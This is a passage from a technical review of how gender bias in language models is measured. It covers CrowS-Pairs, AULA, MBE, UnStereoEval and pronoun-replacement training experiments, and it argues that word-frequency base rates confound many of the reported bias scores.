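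The quality of the sentences limits all of these results. Pikuliak and colleagues cite an audit that accepted only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs examples as free of problems. Kaneko and Bollegala give their own example of a flawed pair, in which Kenny is late because he was shopping for a phone or for a dress. People buy phones and dresses at different rates, so a model could score one sentence higher even if it had learned no stereotype.

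### Newer scoring methods bring frequency back

Both older scores remain in use. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for measuring and reducing bias, includes the CrowS-Pairs score and AUL. Other researchers have kept the CrowS-Pairs sentences but changed the scoring, often in ways that remove the original score's protection against word frequency.

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) replaced the original score because of concerns about how well calibrated pseudo-likelihoods are. The new score masks the modified words and compares their probabilities, as StereoSet does. The result now depends on how common those words are, such as *trailers* and *mansions* in a pair about where people live, or *he* and *she* in a gender pair.

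Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, used the full pseudo-log-likelihood, which scores both modified and unmodified words. They compared the gender scores the two benchmarks gave a range of encoders, including versions with reduced bias. The rank correlation was only 0.325 (p = 0.174), although both benchmarks are supposed to measure gender stereotyping. The correlation rose to 0.447 after they corrected the sentences and rewrote the pairs so that only gender differed, and to 0.667 after they also balanced the kinds of stereotype.

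Zakizadeh and Pilehvar attribute the improvement to better-matched data, but word frequency may also have contributed. Once both benchmarks compare *he* with *she* and score the model's predictions of those words, its masculine default can affect both results in the same way. Repeating the analysis while scoring only the unmodified words would show how much of the agreement depends on this default.

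The same problem affects left-to-right models. *MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on detecting compliance risks during training, scores each CrowS-Pairs sentence by its log-probability. For a pair that differs only in *he* and *she*, the difference in scores is again the base-rate term plus the association term. *MASCRDM* treats a result close to 50 as the goal, but a model with stereotypes could reach it if a preference for masculine words offset them in enough of the stereotype pairs.

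Words that split into several tokens complicate scoring further. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) contains 313 sentence pairs about social groups in the Indian state of Goa, many with names that the models' tokenizers split. It therefore uses Kauf and Ivanova's correction for split words. But its score also includes the probability of the group names themselves, so a rare name lowers the score of its sentence.

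This could affect one of Barbosa and colleagues' main results. In English, two models with broad coverage of Indian languages showed less bias towards groups known only in Goa than towards groups known across India, by 16 and 20 percentage points. They conclude that the models lack knowledge of Goan culture. However, the local names are also likely to be rarer in the training text, and rarity alone would make the stereotypical sentence score lower more often when the contrasting group has a more common name. Scoring only the unmodified words would help distinguish these explanations.

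## Masculine and feminine sentences compared across languages

Benchmarks such as CrowS-Pairs take a lot of work to build in new languages because people have to write and check every sentence pair. Kaneko and colleagues designed the Multilingual Bias Evaluation (MBE) score to avoid this work. It requires only a list of English gendered words and a parallel corpus, a collection of English sentences with their translations. They based the design on the earlier claim that masked language models prefer sentences with masculine words regardless of context.

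### How the score works

The method has three steps:

1. Find the English sentences that contain a masculine word or name, and those that contain a feminine one. Leave out sentences with both, and take the translations of the rest. This gives a masculine set and a feminine set in the target language.
2. Score each translation with AULA, the attention-weighted likelihood of a fully visible sentence.
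3. Compare every masculine sentence with every feminine one, and count how often the masculine sentence scores higher. Give more weight to pairs of similar sentences.

As a formula, with m for a masculine sentence and f for a feminine one:

MBE = 100 × ( sum over all pairs of sim(m, f) × win(m, f) ) / ( sum over all pairs of sim(m, f) )

Here win(m, f) is 1 if the masculine sentence has the higher AULA score and 0 otherwise, and sim(m, f) is the cosine similarity between the two sentences' average vectors in the model's last layer. A result of 50 means neither set has an advantage.

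The two sentences in a pair can be about quite different things, such as a man who plays baseball and a woman who is a nurse. Weighting pairs by similarity only partly corrects for this, since a pair with a similarity of 0.9 counts 1.5 times as much as one with 0.6. The formula has no similarity cutoff, although Kaneko and colleagues write that they ignore dissimilar pairs.

With equal weights, MBE would be the percentage chance that a randomly chosen masculine sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen feminine one. A small difference between the two sets would then move it away from 50. For example, if the scores in both sets were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a masculine average 0.18 standard deviations higher would give an MBE of 55.

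### Results in eight languages

Kaneko and colleagues tested one model per language on translated TED talks and on news articles from Global Voices, with equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences.

| Language | TED | News |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.72 | 54.39 |
| German | 54.69 | 55.12 |
| Russian | 54.59 | 51.00 |
| Japanese | 54.52 | 50.99 |
| Portuguese | 53.07 | 54.99 |
| Chinese | 52.86 | 51.80 |
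| Indonesian | 52.38 | 50.52 |
| Spanish | 51.44 | 51.69 |

All 16 scores are above 50. Kaneko and colleagues report that all are significant except the news scores for Russian, Japanese and Indonesian. But their test seems too lenient. In a later check on Japanese sentence pairs, a score of 48.47% (127 of 262 pairs) counted as significant. A fair coin tossed 262 times would give a split at least that uneven about two times in three.

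Assuming equal weights, the standard error of the TED scores is roughly 0.7 points for both Spanish and Arabic. The Arabic score is about eight standard errors above 50, but the Spanish score is only about two above.

The Japanese and Russian scores were about 3.5 points lower on news than on TED. The models were the same, so the difference must come from the sentences.

### Scores above and below 50

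The formula counts cases where the masculine sentence scores higher, so a score above 50 means the model favours masculine sentences. Kaneko and colleagues state the reverse when they introduce the formula, saying that values below 50 indicate a bias towards men and values above 50 a bias towards women. They give the correct reading later in the same paper.

Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023) repeat the reversed reading in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, but they report only the distance from 50, so the mistake does not affect their figures. Reporting only the distance also hides changes of direction. If a method for reducing bias moved a model from 55 to 46, the reported bias would fall from 5 to 4, although the model had gone from favouring masculine sentences to favouring feminine ones.

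*EuroGEST* contains a similar error. Its printed formula for the "masculine rate" subtracts the masculine sentence's log-likelihood from the feminine one's, so the rate rises when the feminine sentence is more likely. Anyone reusing either score should first check its sign on a sentence pair where the more likely sentence is already known.

### Checks against human-annotated data

Kaneko and colleagues split the human-written gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet into masculine and feminine sentences, computed MBE on them for 11 English models, and compared it with the ordinary paired score. The correlation was 0.63 for CrowS-Pairs and 0.62 for StereoSet, against 0.05 and 0.04 when they matched the sentences at random. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.41 for both datasets. MBE agreed with the paired score on the direction of the bias for eight of the 11 models (72%), and random matching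 agreed for six (54%).

In CrowS-Pairs, the stereotypical sentence is often the one about women, so a correlation with the paired score doesn't show that MBE measures a preference for masculine words. Both scores also apply AULA to the same sentences, so any quirk of AULA could increase their agreement.

Native speakers translated the 262 gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs into Japanese and Russian. The table shows how far the scores from three cheaper methods were, on average, from the paired score on these translations.

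| Method | Japanese (4 models) | Russian (2 models) |
|---|---|---|
| MBE on the human translations | 3.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Machine-translated pairs | 5.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Templates such as "he/she is a doctor" | 21.8 points | 13.4 points |

The templates gave one Japanese model a score of 88.31. Kaneko and colleagues attribute such results to the unnatural sentences, but word frequency could also contribute. They built about 6,400 Japanese sentences from only five gendered word pairs, so each pair appears in well over a thousand sentences. If a model consistently prefers one masculine word to its feminine counterpart, that preference affects the result for every sentence that uses the pair.

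MBE is the closest of the three, but this test was easier than the task MBE was designed for. Every masculine sentence in CrowS-Pairs has a feminine partner with the same context, so the two sets cover the same topics even after the pairs are split up, whereas the masculine and feminine sentences in TED talks are not balanced in this way.

### Frequency as a distortion and as the bias itself

In 2021, Kaneko and Bollegala treated word frequency as a source of error and presented AULA as less affected by it. In 2022, they and two co-authors used AULA to measure gender bias, which they defined as the higher score of masculine sentences.

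These two positions are hard to reconcile. If AULA removes the effect of frequency, an MBE score above 50 must have another cause. If it doesn't, MBE includes the distortion that AULA was meant to reduce.

The change is partly in the definition of bias. The 2022 paper defines bias as a tendency to output sentences about one group "given the same context". A masculine default counts as bias by this definition even if frequency causes it, but MBE does not keep the context the same.

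With AULA, the gendered words themselves are also unlikely to determine the result of many comparisons. The difference in log-probability between *he* and *she* should be much smaller when the word is unmasked, and AULA then averages that difference over the whole sentence. It will rarely change the result when a sentence about baseball is compared with one about nursing, because nearly every other word differs too.

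Sentence length may matter more. The attention weights in a sentence add up to about one, so each weight is roughly one divided by the number of tokens. AULA then divides by the number of tokens again:

AULA ≈ (average log-probability per token) / (number of tokens)

If the average log-probability is −0.1, a sentence of 10 tokens scores about −0.01 and one of 20 tokens about −0.005, so the longer sentence scores higher although its words are no easier to predict. This hardly affects CrowS-Pairs, where the two sentences have nearly the same length, but in MBE it could produce a score above 50 just because the masculine sentences were longer on average.

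### A second look at the TED data

In *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the original study used only about a quarter of the available TED sentences. They recomputed MBE on the full data for four of the languages and added English.

They also proposed a stricter comparison, in which the two sentences differ only in the gendered word and any words that must agree with it. They built the pairs in two ways. The first used a word list to swap, for example, *waitress* for *waiter*. The second hid the gendered word and filled the gap with the model's most likely masculine and feminine words, using the word list if only one gender had a word with a probability of at least 1%. For both sets, they counted how often the masculine sentence had the higher AULA score.

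A third test used the model-generated pairs but compared only the probabilities of the masculine and feminine words in the blank, instead of scoring whole sentences. This is a fill-in test without a correction for base rates.

| | English | Chinese | German | Portuguese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBE, original sample | – | 52.86 | 54.69 | 53.07 | 51.44 |
| MBE, full TED data | 52.07 | 46.67 | 45.78 | 46.70 | 48.52 |
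| Word-list pairs | 50.39 | 46.42 | 52.31 | 51.77 | 41.68 |
| Model-generated pairs | 45.49 | 53.15 | 55.43 | 61.04 | 50.74 |
| Direct word comparison | 75.18 | 89.62 | 44.72 | 73.36 | 72.34 |
| Masculine sentences per feminine sentence in TED | 1.69 | 1.75 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 1.97 |

On the full data, all four languages from the original study scored below 50, which reverses the earlier finding. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the random sampling used to balance the two sets, but sampling seems unlikely to explain the whole change. The Chinese score fell by 6.2 points, while its standard deviation across five random samples was only 0.55. A sample a quarter of the size would have about twice that standard deviation, still far less than the drop. Some other difference in the sentences or the calculation probably contributed.

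The stricter comparison doesn't establish which gender scores higher either. In English, Chinese and Spanish, the higher-scoring gender changes between the two kinds of pairs. The English word-list result of 50.39 is compatible with no preference, since the standard error with about 26,000 pairs is 0.3 points.

The last two English scores are the most useful for the frequency question because they come from the same model and the same pairs. BERT scores the masculine option higher in 75% of the sentences when the word is hidden, but only 45% of the time when the word is visible and AULA scores the whole sentence. AULA therefore does not detect the masculine preference found when the word is hidden. This fits its original purpose but makes it a poor tool for measuring a masculine default.

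### How the test corpus can create a masculine default

Yu and colleagues observe that scores from the direct word comparison follow the gender ratio of the test corpus. The four languages with more masculine sentences score above 70, and German, with slightly more feminine ones, scores below 50. This pattern depends heavily on German, because the other four have similar ratios and their scores do not rise with the ratio.

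There is still a good reason to expect an effect. A model that uses context well will often recover the word that was originally in the blank, and in the English TED sentences that word is masculine 62.8% of the time. Suppose that a model has no masculine default and recovers 80% of the masculine words and 80% of the feminine ones. Its score would be

0.628 × 0.8 + 0.372 × 0.2 = 0.577

or 57.7%. On a corpus with equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences, the same model would score exactly 50%.

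This calculation also shows how much the corpus can explain. If a model recovers both genders equally well, its English score must lie between 50, for pure guessing, and 62.8, for perfect recovery. BERT scores 75.2, more than 12 points above that maximum. The Chinese score exceeds its maximum of 63.7 by 26 points, and the Portuguese and Spanish scores exceed theirs by 7 and 6. The test corpus can therefore explain only part of the masculine lean in these languages. The models must also recover masculine words more reliably than feminine ones, which word frequency could cause. Reporting results separately for blanks that originally held masculine and feminine words would remove the effect of the corpus ratio.

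The German ratio is uncertain. Yu and colleagues removed the ambiguous *sie* from their word list. Their rule was to drop a removed word's counterpart too, which would exclude *er* ("he"). Elsewhere, pronouns are much more skewed towards the masculine than nouns, so a list without *sie* and *er* would make German look more balanced than it is. But the list matched 91.7% of the German translations of gendered English sentences, which suggests that other pronouns remained. If *ihr* was among them, it would have inflated the feminine count, because it can mean "her", "their" or "you".

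MBE depends on the test corpus in a different way, because the masculine and feminine sentences can differ in content even when there are equal numbers of each. If the talks described men in more predictable sentences than women, a model could get an MBE far from 50 even if changing *he* to *she* never changed its score.

### Lost gender and grammatical gender

MBE relies on translations keeping the gender of the English sentence. To check this, Kaneko and colleagues looked for the equivalents of *he* and *she* in the news translations. These appeared in over 80% of the German, Portuguese and Russian sentences but only about 60% of the Japanese ones. Japanese often omits the subject, so a translation of "He owns a grocery store" may not show the owner's gender.

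If 60% of sentences in each set keep their gender, both sentences keep it in only about 36% of the pairs. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that the remaining words can still convey gender, because some words often occur near words for men or women. That may be true, but a preference based on those words reflects the sentences' topics, and the frequency of masculine words cannot directly explain it.

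Yu and colleagues' word lists matched even fewer translations in some languages: 46.5% in Indonesian, 45.2% in Russian, 36.6% in Japanese and 19.0% in Arabic. The researchers left these four languages out of their evaluation. The low figures have more than one cause. Indonesian often uses a gender-neutral word, so the translation loses the gender. Russian and Arabic change the forms of words, so a gendered word may be present but missing from the list.

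Masculine and feminine sentences are harder to compare in languages that mark gender on several words. Replacing *Mann* with *Frau* in German *ein guter Mann* ("a good man") also requires changing the article and the adjective: *eine gute Frau*. About 20% of the German sentences that Yu and colleagues extracted contained words that had to change in this way. They changed these words automatically, but any they missed would make the sentence ungrammatical, and a model might score it lower for that reason alone. Hindi verbs can agree with the subject's gender, so Vashishtha and colleagues needed separate masculine and feminine versions of templates as simple as "{PERSON} likes to {BLANK}". In these templates, the verb shows the person's gender even when the name is masked.

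Masculine forms that can also be generic make the comparison even harder. Spanish *niños* can mean "boys" or "children". This ambiguity may be one reason Yu and colleagues' Spanish list matched 114,168 sentences in the TED data, about three times as many as the Portuguese list. However, readers don't treat such words as neutral. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which French and German speakers took masculine plurals to refer to men, even for jobs stereotyped as female, while English speakers followed the stereotypes.

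The Dutch BERT that Klein and colleagues trained behaved similarly. In sentences with a female subject and a stereotypically male job, its representation of the job title counted as female 83% of the time when the title had a feminine ending, but only 9% when the title was generic. The model can therefore represent a "feminine" sentence as masculine, depending on which form of the title the sentence uses.

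Scores from different languages also compare different kinds of words. In *EuroGEST*, the English sentence "I am emotional" does not reveal the speaker's gender, so the test adds *he said* or *she said*. In Slovak, the adjective changes from *emotívny* to *emotívna*. The English comparison therefore depends on how common the two pronouns are, and the Slovak one on how common the two adjective forms are. *EuroGEST* found that the masculine default of left-to-right models varied by language. It attributed the default to masculine forms being more common in the training text and often needing fewer tokens, but did not measure the two causes separately.

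## Tests on sentences without gender-associated words

The preference for *he* should disappear in sentences whose words have no link with gender if masculine words score higher only because of stereotypes, but it should remain if they score higher because they are more common. UnStereoEval, a test by Belem and colleagues, allows this comparison, although they designed it to look for bias where the training text seems to give no reason for it.

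All 28 models tested, including the Pythia, OPT, Llama-2, MPT and OLMo families, process text from left to right, so the results are only indirect evidence about masked models. These models score the whole sentence, including the pronoun, so the base rates of *he* and *she* affect the result.

### How the test selects sentences

Belem and colleagues gave each word a score for its association with gender:

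δ(word) = PMI(word, she) − PMI(word, he)

The word scores are based on how often words occur together within ten-word windows in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, with very common function words excluded. A word's score, δ, is positive if the word is more strongly associated with *she* than with *he*. A sentence's score, MaxPMI, is the δ of whichever word is furthest from zero. The filter keeps a sentence only if its MaxPMI is no further from zero than a chosen limit of 0.8, 0.65 or 0.5. If the scores use natural logarithms, a word at the 0.5 limit is 1.65 times as strongly associated with one pronoun as with the other.

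They first applied the filter to WinoBias and Winogender, two existing sets of sentences about people in various occupations. Because these sets were meant to expose stereotypes, most of their sentences failed the filter. At the strictest limit, 186 of 1,586 WinoBias pairs and 69 of 240 Winogender pairs remained.

Belem and colleagues generated more sentences with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They picked 500 seed words with a δ near zero and asked for five sentences containing each word and *she*, and five containing the word and *he*. They did this three times, with maximum sentence lengths of 5, 10 and 20 words. They paired each sentence with a copy that had the other pronoun, then asked ChatGPT whether each version was likely and dropped the pair if it rated either one unlikely. This left 4,404 to 4,839 pairs in each set before the PMI filter. Six computer scientists checked 100 sentences from each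 set and judged 97% of them neutral on average.

The PMI filter misses some obvious clues to gender. "Brad is known for ___ creativity" and a sentence about John both passed at the strictest limit, and only ChatGPT's check removed them. The filter can also score only 46% of the English vocabulary that Belem and colleagues extracted from the Pile, because δ is undefined unless a word occurs near both pronouns.

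### Few neutral pairs, and no common direction

A pair counts as neutral if neither version is more than 1.65 times as likely as the other. Belem and colleagues summarise the share of neutral pairs as 9% to 41%, which is the range for the five-word set. Across all the sets at the 0.65 limit, the share runs from 3% to 44%, and both the lowest and highest figures come from Winogender.

Tightening the filter made little difference. On the five-word set, going from no filter to the 0.65 limit changed the neutral share by at most 1.3 percentage points. The largest change on Winogender was 11.8 points, but only 107 pairs remained there, which gives a standard error of nearly 5 points. (The error margins printed in the paper are much smaller, apparently because the calculation used 4,404 pairs for every set.)

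The next table shows which pronoun the larger models preferred at the strictest limit. Each figure is the percentage of pairs favouring *she* minus the percentage favouring *he*, so negative numbers mean a preference for *he*. This is the opposite of the sign used for log-odds. The main text of the paper labels these figures as 0.65-limit results, but they match its appendix table for 0.5.

| Model | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | WinoBias | Winogender |
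|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | 57.5 | 36.8 | 36.8 | −72.0 | −56.5 |
| OLMo-7B | 47.6 | 39.3 | 46.6 | −71.5 | −66.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.2 | 18.1 | 30.4 | −55.4 | −46.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 13.2 | 21.7 | 29.9 | −44.6 | −55.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | −27.4 | −5.6 | 7.4 | −64.5 | −42.0 |
| OPT 6.7B | −50.5 | −22.2 | −3.3 | −62.4 | −46.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −51.6 | −26.4 | −3.2 | −63.4 | −53.6 |

On filtered WinoBias and Winogender, all 28 models favoured *he*, the larger ones by 42 to 72 points. On the five-word set, 17 models favoured *he* and 11 favoured *she*. MPT 30B favoured *she* in about 75% of the five-word pairs but in only 4% of the WinoBias pairs.

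Preferences also varied from sentence to sentence. Belem and colleagues report that most models favoured *he* in "The flight cancellation affected ___" but *she* in "___ plans adventurous vacations every year".

### Equal PMI does not mean equal probability

Belem and colleagues expected a model to give both versions of a filtered sentence about the same probability, because the filter excludes words associated with gender in the training text. But the filter uses PMI, which measures association after dividing out the frequency of each word. By Bayes' rule, even without that association, the probabilities of the two versions still depend on how often each gendered word occurs.

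Suppose that *he* occurs three million times in a corpus and *she* one million times, and that *vacations* occurs near *he* 300 times and near *she* 100 times. *Vacations* then occurs at a rate of one in 10,000 for both pronouns, so δ is zero. But *he* still occurs near *vacations* three times as often as *she* does, so a model that had learned these counts perfectly would give *he* odds of 3 to 1, and the test would score it as biased.

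In general,

log ( count(word near he) / count(word near she) ) = log ( count(he) / count(she) ) − δ(word)

The left side is close to zero only when δ is close to the logarithm of the base ratio. With a ratio of 3, a model that matched the counts would be neutral for words with δ between 0.60 and 1.60, and the strictest filter removes all of these words. With the ratio of 1.83 in BERT's training text, the range is 0.10 to 1.10, and the filter removes more than half of it.

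A "neutral" word can therefore be one that is equally associated with both pronouns (δ = 0) or one that occurs equally often near both (δ = the log of the base ratio). UnStereoEval selects words of the first kind, but its test requires the equal probabilities that only the second kind would produce.

This matters only if *he* is more common than *she* in the training text. That is very likely for the Pile, since masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones in nearly all the large English collections where they have been counted. Belem and colleagues also found that 66% of the words in the Pile occur near *he* at least once, but only 44% near *she*. Some of this gap may come from Spanish text, where *he* is a form of the verb "to have".

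The WinoBias and Winogender results also fit the frequency explanation. If stereotypes caused the preference for *he*, removing words with strong gender associations should have reduced it. Across the seven models in the table, the preference grew in 13 of 14 comparisons between the unfiltered and filtered sets, and barely changed in the other. OLMo-7B's margin on WinoBias rose from 57 to 72 points, and the share of pairs in which it favoured *she* fell from 15% to 5%. A base rate favouring *he* would produce this pattern, because the filter removes the words most able to outweigh it.

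Some of the increase could also come from weak associations that the filter left in place. Before filtering, the median WinoBias seed word leans slightly male (δ = −0.23). This is small compared with a base ratio of 3 (1.10 on the log scale), but it is in the same direction.

The smallest model, Pythia 70M, favoured *he* in 68 of the 69 filtered Winogender pairs and was neutral on the other. One would expect this from a model that relies mostly on word frequency, and it fits Liu and colleagues' finding that corpus frequency generally influences the predictions of smaller models more than those of larger ones.

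### The preference for *she*

A higher base rate for *he* cannot explain why 11 models favoured *she* on the five-word set. The problem is especially clear in the seven standard Pythia models, which share the same training text and differ mainly in size.

| Pythia model | Margin on the five-word set |
|---|---|
| 70M | −39.0 |
| 160M | −64.1 |
| 410M | −37.3 |
| 1.4B | −61.3 |
| 2.8B | 54.4 |
| 6.9B | 63.5 |
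| 12B | 21.2 |

The margin moved 116 points towards *she* between the 1.4B and 2.8B models, although the pronoun counts and test sentences stayed the same. A second 1.4B model, trained on the same collection with duplicate documents removed, also favoured *she*, by 59 points.

The differences in probability are also too large for word frequency to explain. Belem and colleagues raised the threshold for neutrality from 0 to 6 on a log scale and calculated the area under the curve of neutral pairs. Subtracting this area from 6 gives the average difference between the two versions, with anything above 6 counted as 6. For MPT 30B on the five-word set, the average is 4.35. The paper describes the scale as powers of ten, but the areas fit the neutral percentages much better as natural logarithms. Even with natural logarithms, one version is typically about 77 times as likely as the other. A base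 ratio of 3 would contribute only a factor of 3, and it would work against this model's usual preference. On WinoBias, the typical factor for the same model is about 5.

The position of the pronoun may be responsible. In the five-word set it is usually the first word, whereas in WinoBias and Winogender it typically comes after eight or nine others. A left-to-right model has to predict an opening pronoun without context, so any preference it has there affects every sentence that begins this way. If training includes few predictions of a text's first word, this preference could be strong and somewhat arbitrary, which would explain why it differs so much between models of one family.

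The sentences in the paper's appendix offer weak support for this idea. The pronoun comes first in 19 of the 30 examples that most models preferred with *she*, but in only 11 of the 30 that most models preferred with *he*. A proper test would report the pronoun's probability separately from that of the words after it. If the opening position is the cause, the preference for *she* has little bearing on masked models, which also see the words after the pronoun.

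Position is probably not the whole explanation. As the generated sentences get longer, OPT and Mixtral lose nearly all their preference for *he*. The filter limits each word's association but not the total, which can grow as sentences get longer. If ten words each had a δ of 0.2 and their effects added up, they would multiply the odds of *she* by 7.4, yet the sentence would pass even the strictest filter.

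ChatGPT's longer sentences could well contain such combinations. Most models preferred *she* in one sentence about spending time with loved ones and another about swimming with turtles. They preferred *he* in one about folding a map and another about dodging a car. Belem and colleagues looked for implicit biases in the sentences and tried clustering them, but found no obvious pattern.

Frequency is therefore a good explanation for the preference for *he* on the occupation sentences, but not for the results as a whole. The closest evidence for masked models comes from the Ettin encoders, which also favoured masculine pronouns on Winogender, though its sentences were unfiltered. Hiding the pronoun in the filtered sentences and comparing *he* with *she* would be a more direct test and would avoid the problem of the opening word.

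### Abstract words lean masculine

Even a better filter might not find neutral contexts, because associations with gender extend well beyond jobs and personality traits. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, examined about 103,000 common English words and phrases in 12 language models, including three masked models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa).

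In each model, they subtracted the vector for *woman* from the one for *man*, did the same for four other pairs, including *he* and *she*, and averaged the five differences to get a gender direction. They then measured how closely each term's vector pointed in the masculine direction and compared this with people's ratings of how concrete the term is, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete).

More abstract terms tended to have more masculine associations in all 12 models, with an average correlation of −0.17 between masculinity and concreteness. The most feminine tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. Among verbs of communication, for example, *crying*, *singing* and *whisper* were among the more feminine and concrete, while *justify*, *condone* and *vindicate* were among the more masculine and abstract.

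When Guilbeault and Desikan controlled for word frequency, the relationship for single words hardly changed, from −0.085 to −0.091. It also held among words of similar frequency. This control matters because frequency could easily have distorted the results: Valentini and colleagues showed that frequent words can look male in tests based on cosine similarity. For phrases, the frequency, length and part of speech of the component words accounted for about half of the relationship, and the rest remained in 11 of the 12 models.

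The relationship for single words is weak and explains less than 1% of the variation between them. It could still shift the average of a set of test sentences if most of them use abstract words. The words that Belem and colleagues accepted as neutral seem to follow the same pattern, with the concrete *baths* leaning female and the abstract *decision* leaning male.

Masculine associations also varied by part of speech. Verbs and adverbs had more of them than nouns for physical things, while adjectives were abstract but not masculine. A set of sentences built around verbs could give a different average from a set built around physical objects, even if no sentence in either set contains a stereotype.

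These measurements describe the vectors of isolated words and phrases, not the probability of *he* in a sentence, so they don't show how much an abstract context would change a masked model's log-odds.

Guilbeault and Desikan also offer an explanation based on images. They collected about 11 million images from Google searches for nearly 40,000 words. Searches for the most abstract quarter of words returned images with faces 12.8% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the most concrete quarter, and 67% of all the faces were male. They argue that abstract concepts become associated with men simply because images of them show more people, and most people shown are men.

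This argument mixes up base rate and association. Showing more people adds women as well as men, so it does not change the ratio between them. The correlation between concreteness and the share of male faces is −0.22, but that figure counts words whose images have no faces as 0% male. The correlation among words with at least one face is a better measure of association, and it is only −0.07.

### Words for people in general

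Sentences about an unspecified person may not provide a neutral context. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, found that words for people in general are used more like words for men than like words for women. They used existing static word embeddings, trained on 630 billion words of web text, to compare 30 words such as *person*, *someone* and *humanity* with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The average cosine similarity was 0.16 with the male words and 0.14 with the female words, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

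Lists of words that describe people were also closer to the male words, by 0.29 standard deviations for 538 personality traits and by 0.26 for 252 verbs.

Some of this could come from the generic use of *he* and *man*. The supplement to *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* reports a check that removed these words, along with *him*, *his* and their feminine counterparts. The difference for the people words fell only slightly, to 0.43.

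The check on word frequency is less convincing. Bailey and colleagues ranked the 74 gendered words by how common they are and found no significant difference between the male and female lists (p = 0.42). Like Kaneko and Bollegala's test of eight words, this gives *laddie* as much weight as *he* and ignores how much the words differ in frequency. Bailey and colleagues also argue that less precise vectors for rarer words would not by themselves favour men, because the errors would have to lean in one direction, but Valentini and colleagues found such a lean in shuffled texts.

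Frequency may explain part of the result, but probably not most of it. Removing the pronouns made little difference, even though they have the largest frequency gap between masculine and feminine forms.

Bailey and colleagues also found that words for women were closer to traits stereotyped as female than to traits stereotyped as male, while words for men were about equally close to both. Bartl and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in BERT's fill-in scores, which base rates could partly explain. That explanation doesn't apply to cosine similarities because, unlike probabilities, they don't have to add up to a fixed total.

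Good and bad traits both leaned male in Kurita and colleagues' corrected scores. These findings support the explanation that any description of a person is associated with *he*, but they come from different models and don't rule out a poor estimate of the prior as the cause.

They also affect the choice of a baseline. The probabilities of *he* and *she* in a sentence about "a person" reflect this association as well as the base rate, so attributing the whole preference for *he* to word frequency would probably overstate the effect of frequency.

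## Experiments that change the training text

Text with more masculine pronouns usually also has more passages about men, more generic uses of *he* and a different mix of topics. Any of these could give a model a masculine default, so a correlation between word counts and the default cannot show that the counts cause it. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the counts, keep everything else the same and retrain the model.

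### Separating the two causes

The table shows how this could work, using invented counts for a corpus of 800 sentences with one pronoun each. Each cell gives the number of sentences with *he* and with *she*. The last two columns are in log-odds and assume a model that matches the counts exactly. The default is the mean over the three kinds of sentence, and the stereotype is the difference between *engineer* and *nurse*.

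| Training text | nurse | engineer | other | All | Default | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 : 40 | 120 : 20 | 460 : 140 | 600 : 200 | 0.76 | 2.48 |
| Each feminine sentence three times | 20 : 120 | 120 : 60 | 460 : 420 | 600 : 600 | −0.34 | 2.48 |
| Pronouns swapped in 50 sentences | 45 : 15 | 105 : 35 | 450 : 150 | 600 : 200 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Every sentence plus a swapped copy | 60 : 60 | 140 : 140 | 600 : 600 | 800 : 800 | 0 | 0 |

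Repeating the feminine sentences equalises the base rates without changing the associations, so *nurse* still appears in 20% of the feminine sentences. The masculine default falls by 1.10, the natural logarithm of the original masculine-to-feminine ratio of 3. This fall is the frequency-driven bias.

Swapping pronouns in 50 well-chosen sentences has the opposite effect. In 25 sentences about nurses, *she* becomes *he*, and in 25 sentences from other contexts, *he* becomes *she*. The totals stay at 600 and 200, but every context has the same ratio of *he* to *she*, so the stereotype disappears and the default rises.

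Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds a copy of every gendered sentence with the genders swapped. This equalises both base rates and associations, so when CDA reduces bias, we can't tell which change was responsible. *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a variant, counterfactual data substitution, that swaps genders in randomly chosen sentences instead of adding copies. On average, it has the same effect on base rates and associations.

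Repeating sentences also repeats all the other words in them and may lead the model to memorise the sentences. A fair comparison therefore needs a second model, trained on text in which the same number of randomly chosen sentences are repeated. Training models at several ratios of *he* to *she* would be more convincing. If the frequency explanation is right, the default should rise by 1.10 each time the ratio triples, while the stereotype stays the same.

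### Replacing pronouns during training

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) repeated the last 7% of training for four left-to-right models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They kept the text and its order the same but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% of training.

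On WinoBias, set up as a multiple-choice question about which pronoun fits a person in a given job, the share of stereotypical answers fell at every model size. The largest model switched from favouring stereotypical answers to favouring anti-stereotypical ones. Scores on a revised version of CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models, though they fluctuated a lot during training.

The pronoun replacement by Biderman and colleagues changed associations as well as base rates, because every job in the altered text appears only with feminine pronouns. Applied to the original counts in the table, the same replacement would add 120 uses of *she* to the sentences about engineers and only 20 to those about nurses. Biderman and colleagues write that their setup isolates the effect of pronoun frequency, but it isolates the effect of the pronouns, which includes both changes.

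Neither test measures the masculine default directly. If half of the WinoBias questions are about stereotypically male jobs, a model that always answers *she* gets 50%. A strong new preference for *she* could lower a high score to 50% even if the log-odds for male and female jobs still differed as much as before. That preference alone could not lower the score below 50%, so the reversal in the largest model suggests that associations changed too. The fall on CrowS-Pairs is also hard to interpret, because its gender score mixes the masculine default with stereotyping.

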